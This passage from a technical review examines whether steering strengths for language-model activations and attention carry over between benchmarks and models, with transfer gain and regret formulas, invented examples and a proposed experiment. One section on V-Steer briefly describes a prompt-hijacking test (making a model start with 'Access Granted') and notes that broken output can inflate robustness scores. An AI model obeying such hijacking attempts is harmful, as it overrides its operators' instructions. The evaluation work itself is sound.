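Whether a strength can be reused also depends on the method. Dalili and colleagues compared four existing methods on TruthfulQA and on UltraFeedback, where a judge compares the quality of answers. Raising the strength of ODESteer, which moves activations in several small steps, greatly reduced answer quality on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Quality was more stable with contrastive activation addition and often improved at higher strengths. Using one strength for both benchmarks could therefore be a reasonable compromise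 for contrastive activation addition but a poor one for ODESteer.

### From instruction-tuned to reasoning models

The same α can also be a different relative strength in a different model. Zhuang and colleagues successfully reused both their vectors and α = −100 on two close relatives of the original model. A vector can't be copied directly to larger models, because their activations have more dimensions. *VERS* carries its direction from Qwen3-1.7B to models of up to 235 billion parameters with fitted affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a shift). It cut tokens by 30 to 35% on 400 MATH problems at all four sizes tested. Because the strength was tuned separately for each model, this result shows only that the direction can transfer.

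Steering is harder to transfer from an ordinary model to one trained to reason. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar tested steering on questions designed to provoke biases such as ignoring base rates. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They trained a linear probe to detect the bias just before the model began to answer, scaled the probe's direction to length 1, and added a fixed multiple of it throughout the answer.

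In the instruction-tuned model, steering smoothly reduced the share of biased answers on the three types of question where the models were most vulnerable, from 69% at α = −5 to 31% at α = 5. None of the answers was incoherent. When Liu and Sreedhar applied the same procedure to the distilled model at four different layers, the share moved up and down by only a few points. At layer 31, it varied by 5 points over the whole range of α.

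The distilled model still had room to change. Without steering, it gave the biased answer on 25.5% of all 470 questions, compared with 33.2% for the instruction-tuned model, and it remained highly vulnerable on some types of question. A linear probe could still detect the bias in its activations, but as in Nwadike and colleagues' number puzzles, detection didn't make control possible.

The strength may have been too low. Based on Louapre's measurements, the instruction-tuned Llama's activations seem to have a length of about 17 at layer 15 and 35 at layer 31, so a push of 5 would have a relative strength of about 0.3 at layer 15 but only 0.14 at layer 31. The distilled model's activations could have different lengths. Increasing the relative strength until the text breaks down would show whether a stronger push works.

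Timing may be another cause, because the probe's direction came from the moment before the answer, and a reasoning model then writes a long chain of thought that can change its conclusion. Liu and Sreedhar found that a linear classifier's ability to detect the bias changed during the chain of thought. They don't rule out methods that adjust the strength as the model works, steer several layers or use sparse autoencoder features.

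Liu and Sreedhar found that even within one model, Qwen3-8B, the directions just before the answer didn't carry over between thinking and non-thinking modes. If Cai and colleagues ran the same model with thinking turned off, their vectors and strengths would need to be retested with it turned on.

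## What do flat and narrow sensitivity curves show about transfer?

A sensitivity curve shows accuracy at every strength with everything else held fixed. When Cai and colleagues used a strength from MATH-500 on AMC and AIME without retuning, they measured one point on each target benchmark's curve, plus the score without steering. How much a transferred strength helps or harms depends on the shape of the target's curve, not the source's. A flat source curve, which papers often present as evidence that a method is robust, therefore doesn't show that a strength chosen from it will work elsewhere.

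### Transfer gain and transfer regret

Let A(α) be accuracy on the target benchmark at strength α. If the source's chosen strength is α_S and the target's own best strength is α_T, then

transfer gain = A(α_S) − A(0)

transfer regret = A(α_T) − A(α_S)

For attention weights, A(1) replaces A(0), because γ = 1 means no steering. The gain can be negative, but the regret can't, because no strength does better than α_T. Gain and regret add up to A(α_T) − A(0), the most that steering could gain on the target at any strength. A transfer gain of 1 point is a good result if the largest possible gain was 1.5 points, and a poor one if it was 10.

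Suppose the target's accuracy varies by at most ε over a range of strengths that contains both α_S and α_T. The two accuracies can then differ by at most ε, so

transfer regret ≤ ε

A flat sensitivity curve suggests that a strength will transfer only if the tested range includes the target's best strength. On hard competition problems, accuracy in *VERS* was only 1.4 points lower at α = 1.0 than at 0.5, but it was higher than both without steering, so the regret at 1.0 was at least 7.0 points.

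If the range also includes α = 0, the transfer gain can't exceed ε either, so a target curve that is flat from zero limits both the possible harm and the possible gain. Flatness is useful when the curve has a plateau clearly above the unsteered score.

Checking the bound requires labelled problems from the target, which could be used to choose the strength directly. The bound is more useful for interpreting experiments on several benchmarks. If most of the benchmarks have a plateau over the same strengths, a similar new benchmark may well have one too.

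### Two invented cases

The table gives accuracy in percent for two invented pairs of benchmarks.

| Strength | Case 1: source | Case 1: target | Case 2: source | Case 2: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| 1 | 82 | 53 | 84 | 55 |
| 2 | 82 | 47 | 79 | 48 |
| 3 | 82 | 40 | 75 | 42 |

In case 1, the source's curve is flat from strength 1 to strength 3, but results on the target differ widely over that range. Strength 1 gives a transfer gain of 3 points and no regret. Strength 2 gives a gain of −3 and a regret of 6, and strength 3 gives a gain of −10 and a regret of 13. Choosing the weakest of the tied strengths would be right here, but measured scores rarely tie exactly. If small errors make each of the three strengths equally likely to score highest on the source, the average transfer gain is −3.3 points.

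In case 2, both curves are narrow, and only strength 1 beats no steering on either benchmark. Because the peaks coincide, the strength chosen on the source benchmark is also the best one for the target. It gains 5 points there with no regret, even though the target's accuracy falls by 13 points between strengths 1 and 3. A flat target curve keeps regret low, but regret can also be low without one.

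Transfer can also work in only one direction. If the researcher in case 1 had chosen the strength on the target, they would have picked 1, which is also one of the best strengths on the source. When two benchmarks must share a strength, it is therefore safer to choose it on the benchmark with the steeper curve, provided the steepness isn't just noise.

### What makes a curve flat or narrow

| Shape | Possible cause | Check |
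|---|---|---|
| Flat | Many strengths work about equally well | Test whether several of them beat no steering on new problems |
| Flat | The edit does almost nothing | Count the answers that change, and raise the strength until the text breaks down |
| Flat | Gains cancel losses | Count corrected and spoiled answers, and plot each category separately |
| Flat | The grid is too short | Extend it until accuracy clearly falls |
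| Flat | There are too few problems to see a slope | Calculate the smallest difference the test could detect |
| Narrow | Only a few strengths work | Add strengths near the peak, and repeat on new problems |
| Narrow | Noise | Repeat with new random seeds and see whether the same strength wins |
| Narrow | Poor units | Plot accuracy against relative strength, or against the logarithm of γ |

A flat accuracy curve can mean that an edit has no effect or that it corrects about as many answers as it spoils. In ChainSearch, for example, difference-of-means vectors corrected five answers and spoiled four, so accuracy hardly changed.

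A flat curve shows less when it is measured on fewer problems. Suppose changing the strength changes the result on 10% of problems. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly the square root of the number of changed results, divided by the number of problems. With 60 problems, that is √6/60, or 4.1 points, so a fall of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. With 500 problems, it is 1.4 points, and a fall of about 3 points would be visible. A flat curve also shows nothing if the benchmark is too hard for the model, as AIME was for Gemma-2-9B-it.

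### USteer: similar curves, different best strengths

*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* introduces USteer, which has no fixed steering vector. At every token, in several of the upper layers, USteer treats the activation as if it came from the last layer. It normalises the activation to get z, and uses the model's final matrix to find the most probable next token. If w is that token's row in the matrix, the confidence score is

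g = (w · z)² / ‖z‖²

The score is highest when z and w point along the same line. USteer calculates the direction that would raise g fastest, scales it to length 1 and adds α times the result to the activation.

For example, let z = (4, 3) and w = (1, 0), and ignore the normalisation. The score is 16/25, or 0.64. The direction that raises it fastest is (0.6, −0.8), so α = 1 moves the activation to (4.6, 2.2) and raises the score to 0.81. Finding the direction requires no labelled data, but steering along it can make the model more confident in a wrong answer. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, USteer raised accuracy by 2.6 points overall and by 14.4 points on the 5% of questions where the model was least confident. The transfer gain may therefore depend on how often the model is unsure on a benchmark.

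In the sweep from 0 to 0.5 on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA (CSQA), accuracy changed smoothly, and a broad range of strengths beat no steering. But for the main results, the researchers tuned the strength separately for each benchmark, and those strengths vary much more than these two curves would suggest.

| Model | | CSQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Chosen α | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
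| | Gain (points) | 3.1 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Chosen α | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| | Gain (points) | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

GSM8K and AQuA both consist of mathematics problems, yet Llama's chosen strength is 0.3 on GSM8K and 0.03 on AQuA. The researchers describe AQuA as more sensitive and searched a finer grid of strengths there. They could not have predicted this sensitivity from the GSM8K curve. However, Llama's gain on AQuA is only four problems out of 254, so 0.03 is an uncertain choice. The paper doesn't report Llama's AQuA score at 0.3, so any accuracy lost by using that strength is unknown.

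The strength chosen for Qwen on CSQA, 0.9, is the highest in the main grid, so the best strength may lie beyond it. On StrategyQA, the researchers steered Qwen's lower, middle and upper layers separately and took the best of nine strengths for each. Out of 229 problems, the model solved one, two and two more than without steering. The researchers interpret this as robustness to the choice of layer, but on such a small benchmark, picking the best of nine strengths could easily produce these gains by luck.

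The sweep on CSQA and GSM8K seems to have used the same test questions as the main results. The researchers say they tuned α on a validation set but don't identify it, and three of their four test sets are validation or development splits. They give a 95% confidence interval for each score, about ±3 points on CSQA and GSM8K and ±6 on the other two. The steered and unsteered intervals overlap in every case but, as with MAGS, that doesn't rule out a real gain.

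The gain on CSQA has better support. Llama answered the questions five times at each of four sampling temperatures, and USteer raised average accuracy by 2.0 to 3.3 points. Sampling luck is therefore unlikely to explain the gain on those questions, but these runs don't measure how much the gain would vary on new ones.

### A narrow curve that still transferred

*Nudging Hidden States* (Ieong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) steers four models that answer spoken questions. The steering vector is the difference between activations at the end of the prompt with and without a cue to think step by step. One version computes a new vector for each question the model has to answer. The other two average the vectors from 100 competition problems, presented as speech in one version and as text in the other.

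The strength and the number of layers were chosen on a spoken version of GSM8K, then used unchanged on four other spoken benchmarks. The results are therefore transfer gains over the same model with a step-by-step prompt and no steering. The table shows these gains in points, averaged over the four models.

| Target benchmark | Vector from each question | Average over speech | Average over text |
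|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | +2.3 | +1.2 | +3.7 |
| High-school mathematics | +1.0 | +1.2 | +2.1 |
| College mathematics | −2.9 | −1.6 | −3.6 |
| Scientific reasoning | +4.8 | +3.4 | +3.8 |

On average, scores rose on school mathematics, which is closest to GSM8K, but fell on college mathematics. Of the 12 combinations of model and vector, eight lowered the college score, two left it unchanged and two raised it. Judging by its scores, the college test appears to have only about 100 problems, so the change for any single combination is unreliable, but the overall pattern is consistent with *VERS* doing more harm on harder problems.

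The gains on scientific reasoning come mostly from one 3-billion-parameter model, Voxtral. The step-by-step prompt lowered its score from 53.5% to 43.0%, and steering raised it to between 54.5% and 57.0%, so most of Voxtral's gain only recovered what the prompt had lost.

Ieong and colleagues also plotted Voxtral's average accuracy on the four test benchmarks against α. Accuracy peaked at a low strength and fell quickly with a vector from each question, but stayed fairly stable with the averaged vectors. Yet at the strengths chosen on GSM8K, the vectors from each question gave the largest average transfer gain, 4.3 points compared with 3.1 and 2.1 for the averaged vectors. The chosen strength transferred despite the narrow curve, as in the second invented case.

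Part of the difference between the curves may arise because α doesn't account for the length of the steering vector. Suppose each question's vector has a shared part of length 3 and, at right angles to it, a question-specific part of length 4, for a total length of 5. Averaging over 100 questions shrinks the specific part to about 0.4 and leaves a vector of length 3.03. The same α then pushes the activation about 1.65 times as far with a single question's vector as with the average. Plotting accuracy against relative strength would show how much of the fragility remains after correcting for this.

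The grid may also have started too high, since seven of the 12 chosen strengths were 0.025, the lowest value in its range of 0.025 to 0.2. The transfer regret is unknown because the published curve averages over the four benchmarks, which may peak at different strengths.

### Attention edits on logic puzzles and marked text

Nguyen and colleagues varied four settings of Attention-Aware Intervention on Logical Deduction and ProofWriter, using Qwen3-32B and Phi-4. They used the same problems as in their main results and don't describe a separate development split. On Logical Deduction, both models stayed above the unsteered score across the whole tested range.

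Phi-4's curves on ProofWriter were also nearly flat, but close to the unsteered score. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that many remaining errors come from choosing the wrong rule or from the final comparison with the question, neither of which the intervention fixes. Gains on some problems could also be cancelling out losses on others. Comparing the model's 600 answers before and after the intervention would distinguish the two explanations.

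The units also mattered. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the median-based bonus with a constant one for all heads, large values reduced accuracy, particularly on ProofWriter. A constant bonus of 3 multiplies a token's weight by about 20 before renormalisation. This could overwhelm a head whose scores are all close together but have little effect on one whose scores differ by 10 or more.

Because the sweep used test problems, the default settings may suit these two benchmarks unusually well. But OLMo-2 32B, which wasn't in the sweep, gained about as much as Qwen3-32B on ProofWriter and more on Logical Deduction, so fitting the settings to the test problems probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

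Strength transfers less easily between tasks that make different demands on attention. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe SEKA, which edits the keys of marked tokens so that the model attends to them more. It strengthens the part of each key that lies along directions associated with relevant text, and a gain g controls how much. The researchers tuned g for each task on problems outside the test set.

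| Task | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Use a new fact that contradicts a memorised one | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| Identify a person's occupation from a biography | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Replace "he" and "she" with "they" | 0.16 | −0.50 |

For Gemma, the best setting on the pronoun task has the opposite sign to the best settings on the other tasks. ZeroTuning's best direction similarly differed between film reviews and logic problems. The Gemma values aren't strictly comparable across tasks, because the researchers also chose the directions and attention heads separately for each task.

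They then varied one setting at a time on 500 test samples. Two Qwen3 models were sensitive to these changes on the task with contradictory facts and stable on the other two tasks. Gemma-3-4B was fairly stable on contradictory facts but erratic on pronouns at high gains. A flat curve for one model is therefore weak evidence that the same task will be easy to tune for another.

### A flat average over nine tasks

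*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a user's request conflicts with the system prompt. Its method, V-Steer, multiplies the stored value vectors of the system's instruction by a factor above 1 and those of the conflicting request by a factor below 1. V-Steer doesn't change the attention weights, so it works with fused kernels.

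This sweep breaks accuracy down by task, which most others don't, though it doesn't test reasoning. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the factor for the conflicting request is zero, with 30 samples per task.

| Factor for the system's instruction | Average of nine tasks | Classification | Extraction | Resisting hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 42.0 | 95.0 | 46.3 | 30.0 |
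| 3.0 | 43.1 | 92.5 | 37.8 | 36.7 |
| 3.5 | 44.1 | 84.2 | 29.8 | 56.7 |
| 4.0 | 44.8 | 80.0 | 26.0 | 75.0 |
| 4.5 | 43.5 | 52.5 | 22.2 | 86.7 |
| 5.0 | 38.7 | 26.7 | 23.0 | 90.0 |

Between factors of 2.5 and 4.5, the average varies by less than 3 points, but classification falls by 42.5 points and resistance to hijacking rises by 56.7. Someone who chose 4.5 based on the average and used it for classification would have a transfer regret of at least 42.5 points.

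Part of the rise in measured resistance to hijacking comes from broken output. In one test, the user tries to make the model begin its answer with "Access Granted". If steering turns the answer into gibberish, the phrase doesn't appear and the model passes. Zeng and colleagues found that very high factors inflated the hijacking scores in this way, and they recommend checking each category before choosing a strength.

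The grid also needs to extend far enough to include the point where the average drops. The written description covers factors only up to 4.0, where the average is still rising, but the published results continue to 5.0, where the average has fallen by 6 points.

The sweep used a subset of the test benchmark, but Zeng and colleagues chose their default factors, 3.5 and 0.25, using 30 separate examples, so the main results don't depend on settings tuned on the test benchmark.

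V-Steer can also lower scores on general knowledge when it boosts the whole system message and weakens the whole user message. With the default factors, the model followed the system's instruction in 82.9% of simple conflicts, up from 6.8% without steering, but its MMLU score fell from 66.1% to 57.6%. Raising the user message's factor from 0.25 to 0.75 brought MMLU back to 64.2%, and the model still followed the system's instruction in 60.6% of conflicts. Some loss on MMLU is expected because the weakened user message contains the question. Even so, the default strength worked very well on the conflict benchmark but had a transfer gain of −8.5 points on MMLU.

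### An experiment that would settle a transfer claim

None of these studies reports both a strength carried over from another benchmark and a separate curve for each target. One experiment could provide both:

1. Choose at least four benchmarks and divide each into a development half and a test half.
2. Build the direction from other problems, and fix the layer, the edited tokens, the sampling settings and the token limit.
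3. Use the same relative strengths everywhere, starting from no steering and continuing until accuracy clearly falls on every benchmark.
4. Sample several answers per problem at every strength, and record which ones finish.
5. Choose the best strength for each benchmark on its development half.
6. Score every chosen strength on every test half.

The results would fill a table with one row for each source and one column for each target. For the first invented case, if strength 3 happened to win on the source, the table would look like this, in points:

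| Strength chosen on | Strength | Gain / regret on the source | Gain / regret on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 3 | +2 / 0 | −10 / 13 |
| Target | 1 | +2 / 0 | +3 / 0 |

Without separate halves, luck would inflate the measured regret. In the earlier example of ten equally good settings tested on 60 problems, it would average 5.6 points, although the true regret is zero. With separate halves, the estimate may be slightly negative if the transferred strength does better on the test half than the target's own choice.

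Each gain and regret also needs a paired confidence interval. A bootstrap over the test problems can provide one if it keeps all of a problem's answers, at every strength, together. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resampled results. Resampling the development half too, and choosing the strengths again each time, would include the uncertainty in that choice.

A regret that isn't significantly above zero is weak evidence of transfer, because a small test would often give that result even if the true regret were large. A better standard is to set a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and require the whole interval for the regret to lie below it. The whole interval for the gain should also lie above zero, because otherwise an edit that does nothing would pass.

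This takes more problems than most competitions provide. With many answers per problem, the standard error of a difference on MATH-500 is about 0.8 points, so if the estimated regret were zero, its upper limit would be about 1.6 points. If the differences vary as much from problem to problem on AIME, one year's 30 problems would give an upper limit of about 6.4 points. Matching the MATH-500 limit would take about 17 years of AIME problems for the test half alone.

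If a transfer failed, the full curves would also show whether retuning the strength alone could have fixed it.
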